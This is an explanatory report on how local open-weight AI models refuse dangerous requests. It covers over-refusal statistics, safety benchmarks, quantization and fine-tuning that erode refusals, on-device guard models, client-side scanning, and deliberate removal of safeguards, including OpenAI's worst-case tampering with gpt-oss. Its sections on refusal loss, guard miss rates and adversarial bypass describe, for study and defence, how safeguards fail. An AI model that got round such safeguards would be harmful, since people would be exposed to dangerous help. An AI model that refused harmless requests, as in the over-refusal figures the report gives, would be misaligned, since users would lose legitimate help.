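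Refusing outright is often a poor response, even when part of a request is dangerous. Suppose a worried parent asks how many tablets of a medicine would be dangerous for a small child. A model unsure of the parent's purpose could leave out the number, advise calling a poison centre at once if the child has swallowed any, and explain what information to have ready. This would help the parent while giving little help to someone with a worse motive.

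OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completions, with its hosted model GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the model on the safety of its answers and relies less on guessing the user's intent. Trainers can encourage partial answers by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and again for helpfulness, then multiplying the two scores. A dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it doesn't help. The weakness is that someone may combine several partial answers that each looked safe alone.

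### Measuring both errors

A model can make two kinds of mistake, answering a dangerous request or refusing a harmless one, and the second can be far more common even in a model that looks accurate. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If it refuses 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the others, it answers 5 dangerous requests and refuses 1,998 harmless ones.

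| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only about 4.5% of the refusals are right, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by almost a thousand to one. The model would have to refuse fewer than one harmless request in a thousand for half its refusals to be right. The 1,998 wrong refusals may still matter less than the five dangerous answers, since a single dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe, while most people who are wrongly refused lose a few minutes. How to weigh these harms depends on what the model could help someone do.

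Testers therefore use both harmless and unsafe requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a widely used set of 450 prompts, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The lab marks the test as saturated, meaning leading models now score too well for it to distinguish between them.

Youden's J is one way to combine the two errors. It is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. Applied Scientific uses this measure on RefusalBench, a set of biology prompts of which 75 call for refusal and 235 do not. The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing and scored 0.01. Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, refused more than 90% of prompts in every group and scored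 only 0.09.

The invented model above would have a J of 0.93, which looks excellent even though the model makes 21 wrong refusals for every right one. Small test sets also make over-refusal hard to measure precisely. A model that refused none of 235 harmless prompts could still have a true over-refusal rate of up to about 1.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean nearly 1,300 wrong refusals in the example.

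The Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, weighs the errors differently. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench. The fifth, Artificial Analysis's own, tests whether models still refuse harmful requests that are disguised in common ways. Each model receives harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with refusals weighted more heavily.

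Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, since a motivated misuser could do the same. It tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may block a request before it reaches the model. A gap in the index between an open-weight model and a closed one may therefore come from filters as well as training. Comparing open-weight models with each other is more useful for someone choosing a local model, because it measures the refusals trained into the weights.

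The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias, and subjects that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. This makes it easier to agree on the right answers, but the index is less informative about dual-use questions, which are the hardest to write a refusal policy for.

### What current open-weight models refuse

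Published documents describe some models' safety training in more detail than others'. OpenAI names the method it used for gpt-oss, as described above. Gemma 4 31B is the larger relative of the versions that fit on phones. According to its card on Nvidia's site, the training data was filtered for safety and for sexual abuse material, but the labelling method is undisclosed.

Test results differ on whether open models are less safe than closed ones. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that open models appear to have weaker guardrails. But Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that open models matched the leading closed model it tested on standard safety tests, even though it gave no credit for requests that a provider's filter had blocked.

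The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from October 2025, on a scale where 1 is best. On a set of simple harmful requests, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98. On HarmBench, a harder test, they scored 0.66 and 0.47. Closed models also varied widely on HarmBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40, so a closed model is not necessarily better at refusing. All of these models scored 0.95 or higher on *XSTest*, which measures needless refusals, so the models that did poorly on HarmBench were not much better at avoiding needless refusals.

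Skilled attempts to get round refusals lower the scores further. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL. The models did well on standard tests, but in the worst adversarial case fewer than 6% of responses were safe.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models that a clinic could run on a single graphics card, each with seven or eight billion weights. Before any compression, the models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of 450 harmful medical requests. Meditron-7B, which its developers had trained further on medical guidelines and research papers, refused the fewest. Training a model on more medical knowledge does not teach it to refuse, and a hospital that picks a model for its specialist training may get fewer refusals than it would from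 a general-purpose one.

Some users of small models have the opposite complaint. In *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of three small Gemma 4 models objects that they reason about safety even for basic requests. The user wants developers to limit safety training in local models to what the law requires. One complaint isn't enough to tell how often the models refuse wrongly, but it points to a problem that refusal rates don't measure, since a model can spend time reasoning about safety and then answer anyway.

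### What compression does to refusals

Quantization makes many local models practical by storing their weights in fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights heavily. This rounding can make the model refuse less reliably, even when it otherwise seems to work as before.

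The clinical models that Twagirayezu and Mitra tested kept nearly all of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions when compressed to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 2% of its accuracy on the two medical knowledge tests, but it refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests than the uncompressed model. Meditron's refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. The researchers counted refusals mainly by searching for keywords, a method that can misclassify unusual answers. Even so, the differences between models were much larger than the effect of compression.

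*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether good general performance shows that a compressed model is still safe. It compares 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two common ways of compressing weights to 4 bits.

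| Model | Method | Change in refusals, in percentage points | Change in text quality, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion weights | GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
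| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |

The smallest models lost the most refusals, and within the Llama family the version with one billion weights lost about three times as many as the one with three billion. Six models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training. The results also depend on how refusals are counted, and the largest change was about 57 points instead of 68 when an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal.

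People who run models on their own computers often use another format, GGUF, which comes in several degrees of compression. Its results were more reassuring. Versions with roughly 5, 6 and 8 bits per weight changed the refusal rate measured by the judge by less than three points. Problems grew at 2 and 3 bits, and one of the six models failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks at about 4 bits.

He also looked for a cause and found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true across the compressed models, including those that still refused harmful requests, so it did not predict which would fail. Developers therefore have to test the refusals of the compressed copy itself. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to repair refusals after compression.

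Compression has sometimes accidentally strengthened refusals rather than weakening them, according to earlier work cited in *Silent Alarm* (2026). The same can happen when a program compresses the KV cache, the working memory that holds a model's calculations about the conversation so far. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful prompts with an uncompressed cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache, 76.6% with a 3-bit cache and only 34.7% with a 2-bit cache.

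A model's refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while its responses to individual prompts change in both directions. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered.

### Training refusals without erasing knowledge

Refusals are hardest to train in fields such as virology, where the same facts help both vaccine developers and people who want to cause an outbreak. Lee, Han and Yun propose a method called Token Inoculation, which keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but teaches the model not to use it by default.

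The researchers first scored sentences in a collection of biology papers by how closely their wording matched hazardous topics. They put a special marker token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold and continued the model's pretraining on the marked text. They then fine-tuned the model on hazardous questions, training it to give the hazardous answer when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. The marker is absent in ordinary use, so the model refuses.

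Lee and colleagues tested the result on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, and on parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the goal is a low WMDP-Bio score and a high MMLU score. In the table, "vanilla refusal" means the same fine-tuning without the hazardous answers.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | WMDP-Bio, Token Inoculation | MMLU, original | MMLU, Token Inoculation | MMLU, vanilla refusal |
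|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 64.6% | 17.4% | 63.9% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8% | 26.4% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.8% | 30.2% | 71.9% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.2% | 17.9% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8% | 22.1% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 59.5% |

Vanilla refusal training pushed WMDP-Bio scores below 8% in every model, but it also greatly reduced general knowledge. Token Inoculation kept about 93% of the original MMLU score in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The smallest Qwen model and the Llama model kept only about 78%, so the method works less well on some of the models people are most likely to run at home. DPO did worse than Token Inoculation on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a WMDP-Bio score of 37.5% and an MMLU score of 44.9%.

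Token Inoculation reduced over-refusal, but it remained substantial. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 97 after vanilla refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. When the Token Inoculation version had to write out its answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the ordinary virology ones. At least one judge found actionable content in 6.9% of its responses to the hazardous questions, compared with 45.0% for the original model.

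Lee and colleagues think the refusals become more precise because the model has learned what the dangerous answer would contain. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

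That knowledge stays in the weights, and the training even repeats it. The researchers designed the method for a closed model on a provider's servers, where the provider controls the marker and users see only the output. On such a service, users who typed the marker into their own question gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often. Lee and colleagues say their method does not address threats from anyone who holds the weights, and that an open-weight release would also need defences that act directly on the weights.

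## Filters that run beside the model on the device

A model's trained refusals can weaken when someone compresses it or fine-tunes it on harmless data. A separate filter has its own weights, so these changes to the model don't alter it. Most such filters are guard models, which are usually small and label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. The program running the assistant sends each request to the guard first and passes it to the main model only if the guard labels it safe.

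### How a guard model works

Later filters follow the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. It reads the user's request, alone or with the model's answer, and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category number. Version 3 has 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and defamation.

A filter can check the request before the model responds, which avoids generating a bad answer. It can also check the answer, which catches harm that the request did not reveal. For example, asking which cleaning products to keep apart is an ordinary safety question, and only the answer shows whether the model gave a warning or instructions for mixing them.

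Many guards also produce a score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open-weight guard with three billion weights that takes its policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The guard computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

The program flags the text if s reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard with a separate threshold for each category, so an app can be strict about the gravest harms and more lenient about subjects people usually raise for good reasons.

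A guard's threshold can matter as much as the choice of guard. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for requests that some policies would allow. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful requests when they counted "controversial" as harmful, and 80.6% when they did not. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds that a guard can rank texts well from safest to most harmful and still set its threshold poorly.

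When the guard flags a request, the program can show a refusal, offer a helpline number, pass the request to a slower and more accurate guard, or keep a record. Flagged answers are harder to handle, because the program can either hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it, which makes the user wait, or check the text as it appears, which may mean cutting it off partway.

### Two filters built for phones

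Memory is the tightest limit on a phone. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, tested a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory and found that, with other apps open, less than 2.5 gigabytes remained for a language model and its working memory. A guard running at the same time has to fit in that space too.

Meta's compressed Llama Guard 3-1B takes up about 440 megabytes. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, started from a general model of 2.8 gigabytes and shrank it in several steps:

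- They cut the number of layers from 16 to 12 and made the remaining layers narrower.
- They stored the weights in 4 bits and fine-tuned the model with the rounding in place, so that it learned to work despite the lost precision.
- They removed nearly all of the output vocabulary. A general Llama model chooses among about 128,000 tokens, but a guard needs only 20 for its verdict and categories.
- They trained the small guard to imitate a larger one with eight billion weights.

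Running only on the main processor of a Motorola phone, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict and then produced at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the delay comes from reading the text.

Fedorov and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, R, is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Then

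F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On Meta's internal English test, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904 and flagged 8.4% of harmless texts. The version before compression had an F1 of 0.899 and flagged 9.0%, so compression worsened neither measure in English. It had worse effects in other languages. The paper says the compressed guard matched or beat the larger version's F1 in five of eight, but its table shows four. The share of harmless texts flagged did not fall in any of the eight, and in French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. The paper does not report how often the guard missed harmful texts.

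LiteLMGuard is far smaller, with 15 million weights, which would fill about 60 megabytes at 32 bits each. Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) designed it for phones whose compressed models had started answering harmful requests. The filter reads only the request and decides whether the main model should answer. If not, the app shows a refusal and doesn't pass the request to the model. The filter took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones.

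To train the filter, Nakka and colleagues had ChatGPT write 2,440 prompts covering 61 kinds of harm. Half were prompts a model should answer. On the prompts held back for testing, the filter flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones and missed 1.6% of the harmful ones. Those rates are based on only 11 mistakes, and the test prompts came from the same source as the training data.

The filter also reduced unsafe responses in tests on outside data. On 50 plainly harmful instructions, it cut the small model Phi-2's unsafe responses from 86% to 12%. Llama 3.2, which already refused nearly all of them, went from 2% to none. So a filter this lightweight helps most when the model's own refusals are poor. The paper also reports 94% filtering accuracy, but that figure comes only from harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

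### The strongest small guards of 2026

Most published scores come from the guards' own makers, so the test by Waibl and colleagues, who do not sell guards, should count for more. They compared 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The version of Qwen3Guard with eight billion weights caught 94.9% of the harmful requests, and the version with 0.6 billion did nearly as well. It flagged two of the harmless ones. Larger guards were not always better. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, caught 70.4% of the harmful requests, and Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18.3%.

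Among guards released in 2026, HaloGuard's smaller version has the best published results for its size. Its makers report an average F1 of 90.9% on seven tests of checking requests, higher than the scores of open guards with up to 27 billion weights. It cannot yet check the model's answers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion weights that checks both requests and answers. It scores all its categories in one pass instead of writing out a verdict token by token, and that pass took 26 milliseconds for a short text on a server processor. Its average F1 was 87.7% on requests and 82.7% on answers, about a point below the large Qwen3Guard on each.

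| Guard | Weights | Checks | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B, compressed | 1.1 billion | Requests and answers | 8.4% | Not published | Fedorov and colleagues |
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | Requests | 2.9% | 1.6% | Nakka and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.6 billion | Requests and answers | 0.7% | 7.3% | Waibl and colleagues, requests only |
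| HaloGuard 0.8B | 0.8 billion | Requests | 4.3% | 9.5% | *HaloGuard 1.0* |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the guards. Waibl and colleagues, for example, left out borderline requests, which are the hardest to label. In their test, WildGuard, a guard with seven billion weights, flagged 0.3% of harmless requests and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, but *Safety-Flag* (2026), which averages several benchmarks, reports 13.1% and 10.9%. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper from the makers of a competing guard, compares two small guards directly. On a public set of requests, Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored an F1 of 0.85 and the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B scored 0.73.

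Waibl and colleagues ran the local guards on server processors. Someone who compresses Qwen3Guard for a phone would need to measure its errors again, just as they would need to retest a compressed model's refusals. Guards that watch an assistant operate other apps need even more memory. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes one that reads the phone's screen. A version with two billion weights took a median of 4.7 seconds per check and used 3.67 gibibytes of memory, more than the phone in Shekar and colleagues' test had free.

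### Two filters in series

An app can run two filters and block a request if either one flags it. Suppose the first wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, while the second wrongly flags 1% and misses 20%. If their errors are independent, a harmless request gets through only when both filters pass it, so the combined false alarm rate is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98%.

A harmful request gets through only when both filters miss it, so the combined miss rate is

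0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

The second filter cut misses to a fifth but added about one false alarm per hundred harmless requests. GLiGuard's developers saw the same trade-off when they added further checks to its basic verdict. Its score rose from 93.4% to 98.7% on a set of plainly harmful prompts, but fell from 73.0% to 66.9% on a mixed set with many borderline ones.

Multiplying the two filters' usual miss rates assumes that their misses are independent. This assumption is weak because requests that fool one filter are often hard for the other too. The true combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed requests that the second also misses. If the first filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the second usually misses 20%, the estimate is 2%. But if the second misses 60% of what the first let through, the combined rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, three times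 the estimate. In the worst case, the second filter misses everything the first missed and adds only false alarms.

Real guards share weaknesses. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-0.6B and WildGuard each missed 7% to 8% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.55% of requests. But both did much worse on self-harm, where they missed 20% and 18%, than on chemical and biological weapons, where they missed 1% and 3%. Multiplying their miss rates within each category and then averaging gives about 0.88%, so shared weak categories alone raise the expected rate of joint misses by 60%. The two guards may also tend to miss the same requests within a category, which would raise it further.

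A guard and the model it protects may also share blind spots if a developer builds both from the same pretrained model or trains both on similar examples. An app maker who wants a reliable figure for how many harmful requests get through has to test the guard and model together on the same requests.

### Whom a filter serves

A filter works when the user wants it or when someone else manages the device. It protects ordinary users if compression has removed some of the model's refusals. A parent can put an assistant with a filter on a child's tablet and keep the administrator password. An app maker can apply a stricter policy than the model's developer chose, and an employer can do the same on work laptops. None of them has to retrain the model or send conversations off the device.

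Someone who controls the software can leave the guard out, however accurate it is. A user can also bypass a guard without removing it, by switching to an app that lacks one. Nakka and colleagues built LiteLMGuard into a single chat app, so it doesn't filter models in other apps, and they suggest making it a service that covers the whole phone. A sealed operating system can keep such a service in place, as Android does with the filters around Gemini Nano.

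### Blocking and reporting

A filter that only blocks requests can keep a conversation entirely private. It checks the request, shows a refusal and keeps no record of either. A filter that reports requests discloses them to someone else, such as a parent, an employer, a company or the police. Both may use the same classifier, but its mistakes have different consequences.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, the two invented filters would catch 98 of the dangerous requests and flag about 2,977 harmless ones if their errors were independent. If the filters block flagged requests, about 3,000 people with harmless questions have to rephrase them or look elsewhere. If the filters report flagged requests, someone receives about 30 innocent conversations for every dangerous one, some of them perhaps about illness, sex or a violent partner. People who know this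 may stop asking such questions, even ones that no filter would have flagged.

In 2021, Apple planned a feature that would detect nude images in children's messages and notify the parents of children under 13 who viewed or sent one. Critics warned that the notifications could expose a child to an abusive parent, and Apple released the feature without them. The feature blurs the image, warns the child and offers ways to get help.

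### The dispute over client-side scanning

Client-side scanning means checking content on a person's own device and reporting matches to someone else. The argument over it began with encrypted messages and photos. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. Apple's staff would be able to review the matches only after there were about 30. Apple paused the plan within weeks and dropped it in 2022.

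In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists and security specialists argue against client-side scanning. Their main objection is that it moves the search from what people share to what they keep on their own devices, and applies it to everyone, including people not suspected of anything. The limits of the search then depend on policy, because whoever controls the list of targeted material can add to it, and users have no good way to check what it contains. They also argue that scanning works badly against its main targets, because offenders can study the copy of the scanner on each device and learn to evade it. They add that others can exploit the scanner to make harmless files trigger a report.

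*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors in Britain's signals intelligence agency and its cyber security centre, defended scanning on the device. It argued that encryption that shuts out the provider also prevents it from finding abuse, which harms the victims. Scanning on the device could leave the encryption intact and reveal only matches with a list of known abuse material. To stop a government from adding other material, the system could require several independent child protection groups to vouch for the list. Levy and Robinson saw no reason why such scanning could not be safe in many situations, and thought people should judge each design on its details.

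The safeguards for scanning for known images fit AI conversations poorly. Independent groups can check a list of known images, and an exact copy of one is strong evidence. Dangerous requests can always be reworded, so a scanner would need a guard model with error rates like those above. Nobody could inspect the model's billion weights to confirm that it flags only requests about weapons and not, for example, political dissent. Abelson and colleagues' objections are therefore stronger here than they were against Apple's plan.

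So far, mainly hosted AI services have alerted others to what users say in conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers check conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may alert the police if a threat is imminent. The next month it began alerting parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. The best-known scanning law under debate, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covers hosted files and messages between people. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a position that would leave scanning voluntary.

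Extending such reports to a local model would require a connection through which conversations could leave the device. The reports would also miss many of the people they were meant to catch, because a determined misuser could remove the scanner along with the guard, while ordinary users would keep it. To prevent its removal, a government would have to restrict which software people may run on their own computers, a far larger step than requiring a filter.

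### Reports that do not identify anyone

Aggregate reporting would tell a developer how often filters flag requests without revealing whose. One method, randomised response, gives each report a random chance of being false. Suppose each device answers once whether its filter flagged a weapons request that month, telling the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. No single answer proves anything about its owner. If p is the true share of devices with a flag, the expected share r that answer "yes" is

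r = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p,

so the developer can estimate p as 2r − ½. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

With a million devices, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.17 percentage points, at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect an update that doubles flags from 5% to 10% of devices, which might reveal a faulty filter. It is not enough to measure something that happens on one device in a thousand, because the margin of error is larger than that rate, and serious misuse is probably rarer still. The privacy loss also adds up if devices report every month. Even a perfect count would include the filter's false alarms, and it would not help anyone find or stop a particular person misusing the model.

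After a filter blocks a request, the app can offer to send developers a detailed report. It shows the user exactly what it would send and asks for approval, with "no" as the default. People whose questions were wrongly blocked have a reason to agree, and their reports give developers the borderline examples that guards most need for training. A child's app could similarly offer to tell a parent or a counsellor. People planning harm will decline, so user-approved reports can improve a filter but cannot replace a hosted provider's monitoring.

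## How modification removes refusals, and what danger it releases

A small change to a model's weights can weaken its refusals, whether or not the person making the change intends that. The resulting danger depends on what the model could already do.

### Why a trained refusal is fragile

Refusal training mostly changes which questions a model answers and has much less effect on the information stored in it. Before this training, the model assigns some probability to a helpful answer to a dangerous question. Refusal training moves most of that probability to refusals, and later training can move it back without adding any new information about the subject.

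Refusals are also a small part of what a model learns. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company trained a separate copy to behave safely, and safety examples made up only 1.6% of that copy's fine-tuning data. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals has to undo only this smaller part of its training.

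Researchers are still working out what breaks inside the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own open-weight models, cites research showing that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes refusal as a routing mechanism on the output side of the model, which fine-tuning can disrupt. This would explain why refusals break easily and why developers can often recover them. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or training that changes the weights too aggressively.

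### Losing refusals by accident

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model to write letters to patients. All the training examples are harmless letters, and none shows the model refusing a request. Training rewards only better letters, so the weights that produce refusals can change without increasing the loss.

How much safety a model loses depends on which harmless examples the developer chooses, according to research cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). A school that adapts the same model to give feedback on essays may therefore lose more or less safety than the clinic, so neither can rely on the other's tests.

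Both can protect the refusals by mixing safety examples into their training data. The loss then has two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) L_task(θ) + λ L_safety(θ).

Here θ is the weights, L_task is the loss on the clinic's letters, and L_safety is the loss on the safety examples, which should again include harmless requests that look dangerous. The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the safety examples count. A change that improves the letters but weakens the refusals now raises L_safety, so training discourages it.

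A small share of safety examples may be enough, as it was in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. The clinic still has to test its own model, and Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's training data, training method, design, tools or form of release.

The simplest test gives the same harmful and harmless prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the original refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and the adapted version refuses 85%. With 200 harmful prompts, the margin of error on that ten-point drop is about six points, at 95% confidence, so the clinic can be fairly sure that the refusals have weakened. With only 50, the margin is about twelve points, and the drop could be chance. (These figures treat the two tests as independent samples.)

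Developers who publish models increasingly tell others to test the safety of what they build. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises anyone building on its Inkling model to evaluate safety for their own purpose, language and users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for developers to record whether they compared an adapted model with the original and tested it for any loss of safety. The clinic's suppliers could also use this checklist.

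Even a model's original developer can weaken its refusals during development. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate of Beam's safety-trained copy on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but it also made the copy answer 10.5% fewer harmless requests. Reflection AI then combined this copy with a second one trained for coding and other skills. The combined model refused 4.4% fewer harmful requests than the safety-trained copy and answered 9.9% more harmless ones. The company knew about the loss because it had measured both rates at each stage.

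### The safety gap

The safety gap is a model's dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its dangerous capability with them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate it. Measuring the gap directly would require dangerous questions with expert answers, which would themselves be dangerous to publish, so the method combines two safer measurements.

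The first, c, is the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with. The second, a, is its accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, which are harmless in themselves. Multiplying them gives a rough score for dangerous capability, so the gap is

G = c₁a₁ − c₀a₀,

where 1 marks the model without safeguards and 0 marks the model with them.

The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95%. Altering the models barely changed their knowledge. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the Llama model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

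To see why the gap grows with size, suppose both of those models comply with 5% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 95% without them. With safeguards, the small model scores about 0.03 and the large one about 0.04, so they look almost equally safe. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's score by about 0.50, to 0.52, and the large model's by about 0.77, to 0.81. A developer who tests only the released version would miss nearly all of the difference between the two models.

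Raw accuracy also overstates the small model's knowledge, because guessing among four answers scores 25% on average. After correcting for guessing, the small model's accuracy is 40% and the large one's is 80%, so the difference in knowledge is wider than in the first calculation.

The score is only a proxy, and it may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive tampering. One Llama model with 70 billion weights complied with more dangerous requests than the others even before anyone altered it.

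Removing safeguards sometimes made models worse at answering harmless questions. Some altered versions scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though larger models lost less. Others did about as well as the originals, so developers cannot count on this damage to deter tampering.

*Guardrails Under Test* reports the same jump in compliance in a 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorist use of technology. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models fully refused 57% of the requests. The two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100%. Each request was a single question with no follow-up, so the other models might have refused less often in a longer conversation.

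Because the gap grows with model size, Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate it before training, when they decide how large a model to build and how much to spend on safety.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that other developers had estimated harm from how often their released models refused. A determined attacker would alter the model first, so OpenAI wanted to know how much help an attacker could get from the altered model.

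The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two areas with potential for severe harm. They left out self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level. They did not publish the altered weights.

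The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, the training changed very little. The released model had never refused the test tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. In simulated computer networks, neither version could complete an attack without hints.

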